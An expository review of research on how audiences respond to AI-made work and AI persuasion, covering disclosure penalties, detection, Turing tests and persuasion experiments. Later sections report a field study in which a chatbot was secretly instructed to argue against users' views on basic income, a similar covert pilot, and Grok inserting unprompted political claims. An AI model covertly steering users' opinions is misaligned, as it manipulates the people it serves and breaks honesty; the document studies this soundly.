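The AI label lowered ratings by 0.28 standard deviations but had no measurable effect on what people would pay. The average offers differed by 0.2 cents. The two groups also offered similar amounts of work and spent about the same time reading.

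The price result is consistent with the fall in ratings. A reader whose rating was one standard deviation higher offered about 4.8 cents more, so a fall of 0.28 standard deviations would predict a drop of only about 1.3 cents. The reported p-value of 0.86 implies a margin of error of about 2 cents. So the experiment rules out a large loss of sales among people already halfway through a story, but not the small loss that the ratings would predict. It also can't show how many readers would refuse to start an AI-labelled story.

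### Does familiarity shrink the penalty?

The disclosure penalty might fade as people get used to AI writing, but Raj, Berg and Seamans found no consistent link between familiarity and the penalty across the 16 experiments. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), an early paper from the same research programme, reports that people who knew tools such as ChatGPT well marked down AI-labelled first-person poems less than others did, though the statistical support was weak (p = 0.076 for creativity and 0.089 for quality).

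*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) also suggests that familiarity with ChatGPT may change the effect of disclosure. In the paper's experiment, disclosure lowered quality ratings for both essays and stories, most clearly when AI had generated content.

Comparing people who are familiar with AI to people who aren't at one point in time is a poor substitute for following an audience over time, because heavy chatbot users may have liked AI from the start. The 16 experiments span 15 months, and the penalty was still there at the end, but the stories, labels and rating scales changed along the way, so the experiments don't show whether it grew or shrank.

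The amount of AI content around a reader may also matter. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper about suspicion in Amazon reviews, describes earlier research on a "Replicant Effect", in which people distrust AI-written text when they believe they are looking at a mixture of human and AI work. Amazon sells both, so the penalty could rise as AI books arrive and then fall if readers came to assume that every book involved AI.

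### Who can recognise AI writing

Average readers often can't tell machine-written text from human-written text. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) reports that when 1,054 participants judged the source of news texts, they gave human and machine-written ones almost identical scores. People can do better in other media. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges of spoken dialogues were right about 73% of the time.

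Some readers are far better than average at detecting AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to judge whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 non-fiction articles and to explain their answers. The majority vote of five people who frequently used AI for writing was wrong about only one article. These five had no special training, and remained accurate when the researchers paraphrased the AI text or edited it to seem more human.

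A majority vote is more accurate than the individual voters. If the five readers made their mistakes independently, each would need to be right only about 93% of the time for the group to misjudge one article in 300. An individual accuracy of 93% is still very good, and if such readers became common, s in the formula would rise sharply for AI-written articles and stay low for human ones. The disclosure penalty would then apply even without labels.

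It is unclear whether using chatbots creates this skill, because people who write with them every day may already be unusually attentive readers. The advantage also seems to depend on the task, since frequent chatbot users have not consistently done better than other people in Turing tests.

### Turing tests with one accidental anchor

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each judge chatted for five minutes with a single partner and decided whether it was a person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each judge chatted with two partners at once, one human and one machine, and decided which was human. Some AI systems were instructed to adopt the persona of a laid-back young person who uses slang. Both tests included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

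| Chat partner | Judged human, one partner (2024) | Chosen over a real person, two partners (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5, persona | 50% | |
| GPT-4, persona | 54% | |
| GPT-4o, no persona | | 21% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | | 36% |
| GPT-4.5, persona | | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, persona | | 56% |
| Real people | 67% | |

GPT-4.5's score doubled when it had a persona, so the table measures a model together with its instructions. Judges in the 2024 study also took a third of the real people for machines. Jones and Bergen attribute this to changing assumptions about AI, arguing that as people expect more of machines, they find it harder to recognise a human and begin to doubt everyone. In an earlier exploratory study by the same researchers, judges recognised 66% of the real people as human, according to *Who are you?* (2026), so there is no sign of a change between the two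 studies.

Unlike the other format, the 2025 format can't measure this kind of suspicion. Judges must call one of two partners human however suspicious they are, so growing doubt about everyone would leave the scores unchanged.

ELIZA, an old program that appeared in both tests, comes close to being an anchor item. Its scores of 22% and 23% are not directly comparable because the format changed, but signal detection theory, a standard model of perceptual judgments, allows a rough conversion. If judges call ELIZA human 22% of the time and real people 67% of the time, ELIZA should beat a real person in about 20% of direct comparisons. It won 23% overall, and 27% among participants from Prolific, the recruitment website that supplied the 2024 sample.

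The Prolific figure comes from only 73 games and has a margin of error of about 10 points, so judges' ability to spot ELIZA may not have changed. ELIZA is also a poor guide to how people respond to modern systems, because learning to recognise ChatGPT's polished style is little help in spotting a program that gives clumsy, repetitive replies.

The 2025 conversations contained clues that human judges missed. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested software on 557 pairs of the transcripts. Accuracy on these pairs was 54.6% for the human judges, 89.4% for the detector GPTZero and 77.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the newer AI judges may have had an advantage, because their training could have included text from the older models they were judging. Even so, GPT-4.5's 73% score is partly due to clues that human judges in 2025 had not yet learned to notice.

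### The same test with two generations of GPT

The study closest to a repeated test is *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran the same protocol twice, first with answers from GPT-4 and then with answers from GPT-5, using 3,824 human judges in total. Each judge read a short story about a social situation, such as a lie or a misunderstanding, and then two correct answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by AI. Some judges had to pick the AI answer and others the human one.

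The researchers measured judges' skill by d′, which is zero for guessing and rises with accuracy. Skill at picking out the AI answer fell from 1.36 to 0.77 (roughly 75% to 65% accuracy for an unbiased judge), and skill at picking out the human answer fell from 1.10 to 0.27 (roughly 71% to 55%).

GPT-5's answers were harder to recognise than GPT-4's, but they still contained clues. A statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy, and from GPT-5's with 93%. GPT-4's answers had been noticeably long, while GPT-5's were about as long as people's. Judges in the second series still gave length substantial weight and made little use of punctuation and typing errors, which were now better clues.

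Zhao and colleagues suggest that judges relied on habits suited to older models. Frequent chatbot users in the second series were better at picking out AI answers and used the newer clues, which fits this explanation. But they were no better at picking out human answers, and chatbot use made no difference in the first series.

The model and the judges changed at the same time, so these results can't isolate how a changing audience affects the scores. That would require showing the old GPT-4 answers to new judges as well. If the new judges did better than the first group on the same answers, people would have learned, and if they did worse, people would have lost the skill or stopped looking for the old clues. No study described here makes that comparison for stories, conversations or pictures.

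### Suspicion that falls on real work too

On Reddit's r/RealOrAI, people post images and other media and ask whether they are genuine. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) tracks the community's verdicts month by month. The odds that members would mistake authentic content for AI rose by about 16% a month (p = 0.007). The odds of a correct verdict on AI-generated posts also rose, by about 14% a month, although this trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

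Members seem to have become more likely to answer "AI" for any post, rather than better at telling human and AI posts apart, which should have reduced errors for both kinds. In a reception measure, this shift would raise s for both human and AI works, and human authors would begin to incur part of the disclosure penalty.

The posts were different every month, so the trend could also come from changes in what people chose to submit. As AI images improve, members may post more real photographs that look artificial. People who join a forum about spotting AI are also likely to be more suspicious than most book buyers.

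### What people say about AI music and what they do

Surveys can repeat the same question exactly, which rating studies have rarely done. Ipsos has now asked about AI music for Deezer in two successive years, most recently questioning 9,000 people in eight countries. Wendel reports that familiarity with AI grew between the surveys while goodwill declined:

| Answer | 2026 | Change since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
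| Have used AI at least a few times | 84% | +12 points |
| Use AI every day | 25% | +7 points |
| Trust AI | 17% | −2 points |
| Streaming users who would try fully AI-generated music out of curiosity | 61% | −5 points |
| Americans who think AI is a valuable tool for making music | 37% | −17 points |

These figures are evidence against the idea that people come to like AI music simply by using AI more. They don't show that familiarity caused the hostility, which may come from news about artists' lost income or from hearing bad songs. They also measure opinions of AI music in general, so they can't predict how the audience would score a particular song.

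Survey answers are a poor guide to what people listen to. In one survey, 74% thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music, but 57% of new Deezer subscribers had some, so many of the 74% were probably wrong. People who dislike AI music can't avoid it unless they know which songs are AI-generated.

The same thing happened with pictures. In the 2024 art test, 47% of the participants most hostile to AI art chose an AI-generated favourite, compared with 60% of those most favourable, so their opinions made some difference even without labels. But in every opinion group, between a third and two fifths of people chose as their favourite an AI-generated picture that they believed a person had made.

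Attitudes predict what people say about labelled work better than they predict spending. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, people who felt positive about AI were much more willing than others to recommend a story with Claude's name on it. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing. This group rated the AI-labelled story half a standard deviation lower, but offered about the same amount for its ending whether they believed a human or an AI had written it.

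Larger purchases might be different, since a reader who will give up a few cents to finish a story may still refuse to pay $15 for an AI-written novel. Music services could test whether listeners act on the preferences they state in surveys. In the Ipsos survey, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music. Deezer now offers a filter and could compare that figure with the share of its subscribers who switch it on.

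## Laboratory experiments on AI persuasion

Unlike the surveys about AI music, persuasion experiments don't rely on people to judge how they respond to AI.

### How researchers measure a change of mind

Many recent experiments on AI persuasion follow the same steps:

1. The participant rates their agreement with a statement, usually about a policy, from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns the participant at random to a persuader or to a control group.
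3. The participant exchanges typed messages with the persuader. People in the control group chat with an AI system about something neutral.
4. The participant rates the same statement again.

The result is the average shift in agreement compared with the control group, in percentage points. Suppose both groups average 40 at the start. If the average is 54 after the persuasive conversations and 42 after the neutral ones, the effect is 12 points. The other two points would have appeared anyway, perhaps because people reconsider when they answer a question twice.

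*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three experiments concerned ten UK policy proposals, and the fourth concerned donations to charity. The policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers instructed the AI systems to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Their analysis adjusted for each participant's starting opinion and number of earlier conversations.

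Participants were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI. This probably made little difference. In an experiment with 1,500 people, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that an AI label changed persuasion by less than a tenth of a point, while telling participants that the chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.8 points. The penalty for disclosing that AI wrote a story therefore doesn't seem to extend to arguments, but audiences that come to expect chatbots to have an agenda could become much harder to persuade.

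### AI against champions and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited four kinds of human persuader and offered most of them substantial rewards. The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten policy proposals.

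| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople chosen at random | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI's effect was about 13 points. When the researchers estimated a separate effect for each layperson and debater, the largest was 9.9 points, so AI's lead does not come from averaging good human persuaders with bad ones.

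The AI systems' lead depended on the audience. It was 8.7 points among participants who began relatively opposed to the proposal (at the 25th percentile of agreement) but 3.7 points among those who began relatively in favour (at the 75th). Someone who already rates a proposal at 80 out of 100 can move up by only 20 points. The same AI systems would have had a smaller lead in a sample with more supporters.

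In the charity experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, explained what individual donations achieve.

Participants gave 21.3 pence more than the control group after talking with the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking with a canvasser. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the two effects is more precise, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. These results show that AI can affect what people do as well as what they say, at least when the decision costs them less than a pound.

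### Length, speed and the number of claims

The AI systems replied in less than a second with an average of 294 words, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. To find out how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems roughly match the debaters on both.

The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI and no more persuasive than coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Participants' ratings of the AI's argument strength and of how much they had learned from it each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how human it seemed rose by 7.5 points.

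The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. But the researchers never varied the number of claims on its own, so message length, quick replies or an impression of expertise may also have contributed.

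AI's lead is partly a result of the chat's rules. Human persuaders could not paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. The researchers needed these rules to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, but a campaign worker with a file of prepared answers could respond much faster.

### Whether human persuaders can learn from AI

An AI's lead over human persuaders can shrink if the humans improve, even if the AI doesn't change. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues coached 43 of the elite debaters in two four-hour sessions. The debaters could talk with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see which of their conversations had worked, and check what the AI would have written at any point.

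They then wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), which was not statistically significant.

That result doesn't show that the coaching failed. Cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 reduced its effect by 4.2 points. If the number of claims explains that whole drop, and the effect grows with the logarithm of that number, 54% more claims should add about 1.6 points, which is well within the interval. But the debaters had also had more practice by then, and no group returned without coaching for comparison.

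AI's lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points in the first experiment to 4.1 after coaching. (The 4.6 in the table comes from combining the AI results of three experiments.) The debaters' improvement accounts for about half of this drop. The rest comes from a smaller AI effect in the second experiment, which might be due to different models, different participants or chance.

Eight hours is also a short time to learn a new way of arguing. People who read AI-generated arguments every day for years might learn more of the technique, and many would use AI to write their messages. Researchers comparing AI with "human persuaders" in 2030 would then need to specify whether those people had help from AI.

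### What remains after several months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the same policies again. The 2,782 who responded had taken part between five and ten months earlier, with a median of ten.

| | Right after the conversation | 5 to 10 months later | Interval at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders' effect | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |
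| AI's lead | 5.6 points | 1.5 points | 0.5 to 2.4 |

Some of the AI's influence lasted, which is hard to explain if participants had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But most of it disappeared, and the effect of human persuasion was no longer detectable. In the charity experiment, participants showed no sign of lasting influence when they received another £1 about four and a half months later. The researchers had not registered the follow-up analysis in advance.

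Shorter follow-ups suggest that the loss is rapid at first and then slows. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 14% of the effect remained after ten months, whereas a steady loss of 60% a month would have left only about 0.01%. The two studies used different models and participants, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how the effect fades. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments lasted at least two weeks.

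### Ten questions with the same persuader

In ordinary life, people use the same AI system many times. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues had quiz takers discuss ten questions in a row with the same persuader, which let them see whether its influence changed.

Each question had two possible answers, and the computer randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right one or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when their partner chose the answer they argued for. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. The main experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the AI persuader and had 888 quiz takers, some of whom worked alone.

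Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time and a human persuader's answer 59.9% of the time. Claude led by about 13 points on the first question, but its rate fell by about one point with each further question, while the human persuaders' rate did not decline. At that pace, Claude's lead would be about 4 points by the tenth question. A second experiment, with the model DeepSeek v3, found a similar decline of 0.8 points per question.

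Most of Claude's decline came from questions where it argued for the wrong answer. On those, its success fell by 1.6 points per question. When it argued for the right answer, its success fell by 0.45 points, which was not statistically significant.

Liu and colleagues also looked at what happened after a quiz taker caught the persuader arguing for the wrong answer, which they defined as the quiz taker remaining at least 80% confident in the right one. Afterward, Claude's success fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, while human persuaders' success barely changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%.

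This kind of comparison can exaggerate learning, because the questions before the first catch cannot include confident refusals, while later ones can. But the same bias should affect the human persuaders, so it is unlikely to explain all of Claude's drop.

### Learning, repetition or fatigue

Quiz takers may have resisted Claude more over time because they learned that it was unreliable, because its arguments became repetitive, or because they were tired. The best test of the first explanation is in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). In one of its experiments, students had four conversations with GPT-4.5 about reasoning questions. The AI argued for the right answer every time with some students and was wrong every time with others. In a fifth conversation, it argued against a correct answer that the student had given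 confidently.

| What students learned after each conversation | Persuaded by an AI that had always been right | Persuaded by an AI that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 67% | 21% |
| Nothing | 38% | 48% |

Students learned to discount a bad adviser only when someone told them the correct answers. Without that feedback, the difference between the two groups was not significant.

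Quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' experiment could often rely on their own knowledge instead of the persuader's arguments. One question asked whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or "Lassie Armstrong", so quiz takers could tell immediately that a persuader who argued for Lassie was misleading them. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right, while 49% of the initial answers in Jones and colleagues' student experiments were right.

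Jones and colleagues also offer a reason why only the AI persuaders became less persuasive. In another experiment, participants always saw the correct answers. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people in the last conversation if it had been right every time before, but 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. AI also started with more trust, so a bad record could reduce its influence more. In the first conversation, it persuaded 83% of people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%.

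The evidence on repetition is mixed. Claude's vocabulary did not narrow as the quiz went on, and human persuaders' reuse of their own earlier words rose faster than Claude's. But Liu and colleagues also had a newer Claude model count repetitive phrasing and rhetorical habits, and it found an average of 5.3 per conversation for Claude and 3.1 for people. Quiz takers could have tired of these habits even if the words varied.

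The decline in Claude's success is difficult to explain by fatigue or boredom. Tired quiz takers should also have become less responsive to human persuaders, and they did not, unless the human persuaders improved with practice by just enough to hide it. Compared with people working alone, quiz takers were 12 points more accurate when Claude argued for the right answer and 15 points less accurate when it argued for the wrong one. Because these effects were similar in size, Claude's success would have fallen by similar amounts in both cases if people had stopped listening. Instead, it fell more than three times as fast when Claude argued for wrong answers, which suggests that people were checking its arguments more carefully.

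Learning is therefore the most likely explanation, but repetition may have contributed. Jones and colleagues found no general decline over five conversations without feedback, but their experiment was too small to detect a loss of one point per conversation, or four points in total. Liu and colleagues also did not commit to their analysis of question order before seeing the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and a newer model might make wrong answers more convincing or avoid the patterns that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet away.

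The quiz result is weak evidence that the public will become harder to persuade as it gains experience with AI, because people rarely get a correct answer after hearing a political argument. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). If people can't recognise false claims, more conversations give them little to learn from.

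### Earlier results and the effect of study year

Earlier research found much smaller differences between AI and human persuaders. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes Huang and Wang's 2023 meta-analysis of 121 experiments. AI and human communicators were about equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing people's intentions.

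Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, searched only for studies that directly compared language models with humans. They combined 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* measures agreement on a 0 to 100 scale, with a standard deviation of 27 points. On that scale, an average of 0.02 standard deviations is about half a point. The 8.2-point lead over laypeople that Hackenburg and colleagues found would be about 0.3 standard deviations, well above that interval.

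The results behind this average vary widely. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation reflects real differences between studies, with the rest due to chance. The average also depends on which studies are included. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to repeat the analysis with a similar but broader question. The system selected eight studies, one of them by mistake, and the average rose to 0.14.

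The results seem to vary with study year, but these data can't show why. When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in chronological order, the early ones slightly favoured human persuaders, and the average rose to just above zero as they added studies from 2024 and 2025. They caution that newer studies also used conversations more often, while older ones used a single message.

The effects of model and format are almost impossible to separate in this collection. Every GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 result came from a single message, and every Claude result came from a conversation. Only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health. Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for format and topic together and found that GPT-3 models appeared more persuasive than GPT-4 models, but they warn that the analysis has too many variables for 12 results.

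*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports persuasive effects of 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear advantage for interactive chats over a single generic message.

These comparisons cannot show whether audiences changed over the years, because later studies used newer models and different designs as well as different people, and nobody tested the same message again on a later audience.

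### What a single paid conversation leaves out

Researchers pay participants, who know they are there to discuss an issue. Hackenburg and colleagues paid about £12 an hour and excluded people who failed an attention check. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, participants could stop after two turns without losing their fee, but they continued for an average of seven. That suggests real interest among people who had agreed to join, but it is weak evidence about people who would never open such a chat. Reaching people in daily life may be much harder, and *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested this in the field.

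The participants and persuaders were also strangers who communicated only by text. A doctor or a friend may have an influence that a stranger cannot match, and AI's advantage in writing speed would matter less in a spoken conversation.

The largest omission is an opposing persuader. Each participant heard only one side and then answered immediately. Suppose two opposing campaigns use AI systems that each shift opinion by 13 points in the laboratory. If voters talk with both and the effects simply add up, the net change is zero. If one system's effect is 13 points and the other's is 9, the net change is 4.

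The effects may not simply add together, because the first argument might have more influence or voters might stop listening to either side. The standard design excludes this competition effect for persuasion. As more campaigns adopt AI, a system could keep the same laboratory score while its influence on voters fell to almost nothing.

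## Field experiments: AI persuasion in ordinary life

In the laboratory, every participant has the persuasive conversation. In ordinary life somebody has to raise the subject, so an AI system's influence on a population depends on two quantities:

average effect = share of people reached × average effect on the people reached

An AI system can have a large effect on each person it reaches and still have little influence overall if it reaches few people. A company could make its chatbot bring up a political topic unprompted, but users would probably notice. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and this made the news. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, tested a subtler approach, in which the chatbot waited for a natural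 opening to raise the topic.

### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it, with paid tasks such as planning a trip. Their average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

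- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone.
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

The hidden instruction allowed one or two sentences of argument, at most once per conversation, and only where they fit the discussion. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money.

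| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Effect on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in a yes-or-no vote on $1,500 a month | 1 point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Median words about UBI per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The points in the third row are shares of people, not positions on a 0 to 100 agreement scale. The effect of hidden persuasion is only just significant by the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025). It can't be distinguished from zero on the yes-or-no item, and the researchers didn't detect it in any of seven weekly surveys during the trial.

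### Few openings, even on an easy subject

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the first group to encounter UBI, but after five weeks only a third had. They then made the same changes for all three groups, adding an economics story to each user's daily news digest and putting suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen the chatbot mention UBI at least once. Reaching that share at the earlier pace would have taken about 11 more weeks.

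The chatbot mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of the group's 92,308 conversations, or just over two conversations per person. It would have had fewer chances to bring up other subjects, since economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the service, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. It may also have had more chances to mention UBI than it would in ordinary use, because the researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

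### How much of the gap low exposure explains

A mention of UBI did not always argue the side that the researchers had assigned. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who heard such an argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the effect on the people reached, which is 0.068 standard deviations (interval 0.000 to 0.136). The two quantities can then be varied separately:

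| | Effect on each person reached: 0.068 | Effect on each person reached: 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% reached | 0.034, the trial's result | 0.18 |
| Everyone reached | 0.068 | 0.36, as after an open conversation |

The tenfold gap between hidden and open persuasion is therefore roughly a twofold difference in reach multiplied by a fivefold difference in effect per person reached. If low exposure were the only problem, hidden persuasion would have moved the group by 0.18 standard deviations, so low exposure alone would account for about half of the gap. Reaching everyone with the same brief mentions would only have doubled the effect on the group, to 0.068 standard deviations.

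This calculation assumes that the hidden instruction changed opinions only through conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. If hedged mentions also persuaded people, 0.068 is too high. The bottom row also assumes that people who never gave the chatbot an opening would have responded like those who did, but this would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. For exposure to explain the whole gap, the 49% who gave no opening would have to move by about 0.67 standard deviations on hearing the same few sentences, ten times as much as the people the chatbot reached.

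Some of the fivefold difference is probably due to fading. The survey measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but people could have seen a hidden argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for UBI within 24 hours of the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, which is twice the overall figure but two fifths of the open conversation's 0.36. This comparison is tentative, because the researchers hadn't planned it and people's choice of topics determined who was included. The researchers also dropped a second survey planned for four weeks later, so the trial doesn't show how much of the open conversation's effect lasted.

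A pilot on the same service is consistent with this. During the familiarisation period, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot was secretly instructed to argue that social media benefits mental health. For the rest, it was instructed to be balanced. The hidden instruction shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, but the effect fell to 0.10 three weeks later and was no longer detectable after nine. Hidden persuasion can evidently work when the subject is guaranteed to come up and the chatbot can argue at length.

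The trial provides less evidence about repetition. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would find for persuasion. The top third changed their minds no more than the bottom third, even though they went on to have more persuasive conversations (1.87 on average, compared with 0.78). However, if every such conversation had the same small effect, the roughly one extra conversation would add only about 0.03 standard deviations, too little for this comparison to detect. The comparison does rule out that each brief mention was nearly as powerful as an open conversation.

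Even this restrained approach had drawbacks for the service. The group with the hidden instruction was more likely than users of the ordinary chatbot to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and less willing to keep using it (by 0.11). They did not measurably trust it less or send fewer messages during the trial. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully would probably persuade more people per conversation, but more of them would notice. Participants rated the open conversation 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral chat on how much the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

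### The price of a conversation

A campaign that doesn't own a popular chatbot has to recruit people to talk with one. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of doing so. In their first experiment, with 5,198 people, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher raised support for immigrant students' access to college aid by about the same amount. Five weeks later, a little over half of each effect remained.

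The researchers then advertised on Meta's platforms for people to chat with the bot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. If each conversation raises the chance of lasting support by five percentage points, as in the experiment, persuading one voter costs $74. Offering people $1 to take part lowered this to $53, and recruiting through the survey website Prolific lowered it to $48. They estimated that persuading one voter through video advertising costs $100.

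That comparison favours chatbots because it assumes both that a chatbot works as well on the public as on paid survey participants and that a video advertisement has only 1% of its experimental effect. The 1% was the lowest guess among 12 experts the researchers consulted. With the median guess of 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot methods.

Scale is another obstacle. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the bot. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 votes.

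### What election campaigns show about crowded persuasion

The eight-week trial measured how few opportunities for persuasion arise in normal use. It did not test a public saturated with AI persuasion, because only one chatbot had an agenda and the comparison group was observed during the same weeks of 2026. Anything participants had already learned from other AI systems affected every group alike, so comparing the groups does not reveal its effect.

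Election campaigns are the nearest precedent, because voters have long received persuasive messages from all sides. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertising with nine studies of their own. The earlier experiments gave these averages, in percentage points of the vote:

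| Type of election and timing | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Ballot measures | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |
| Primaries | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |

Kalla and Broockman conclude that the best estimate of the effect of contact near a general election is zero. Their own studies, conducted with a canvassing organisation, support this. With those studies included, doorstep visits and phone calls in the last two months had an average effect of 0.6 points (interval −0.5 to 1.7). The evidence for larger effects in primaries and from early contact is mixed. They describe the effects in primaries as clearly significant, but the interval for the average includes zero. The interval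 for early contact also includes zero, unless one excludes a single study with unusually weak results, which raises the average to 3.2 points.

In a few cases, researchers tried the same technique early and late in one campaign. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, doorstep conversations in late August raised support for the Democrat by about 6 points. The effect on those voters had disappeared by election day, and the same canvassing programme had no measurable effect in the autumn. The effect of television advertisements for Rick Perry, a candidate for governor of Texas, fell from 5.4 points to 1.2. The effect of a set of campaign mailers fell from 3.0 points to 1.6, a drop within the margin of error.

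Kalla and Broockman argue that the technique doesn't lose its power simply because the campaign gets crowded. The vast majority of voters in their canvassing studies had received no other persuasive visit at home, so they can't have been tired of canvassers. Persuasion also worked in hard-fought ballot measures, where voters hear a lot from both sides. Kalla and Broockman instead point to party labels, which decide most people's vote in a general election, and to the news, which by autumn has given voters most of the facts a campaign could offer.

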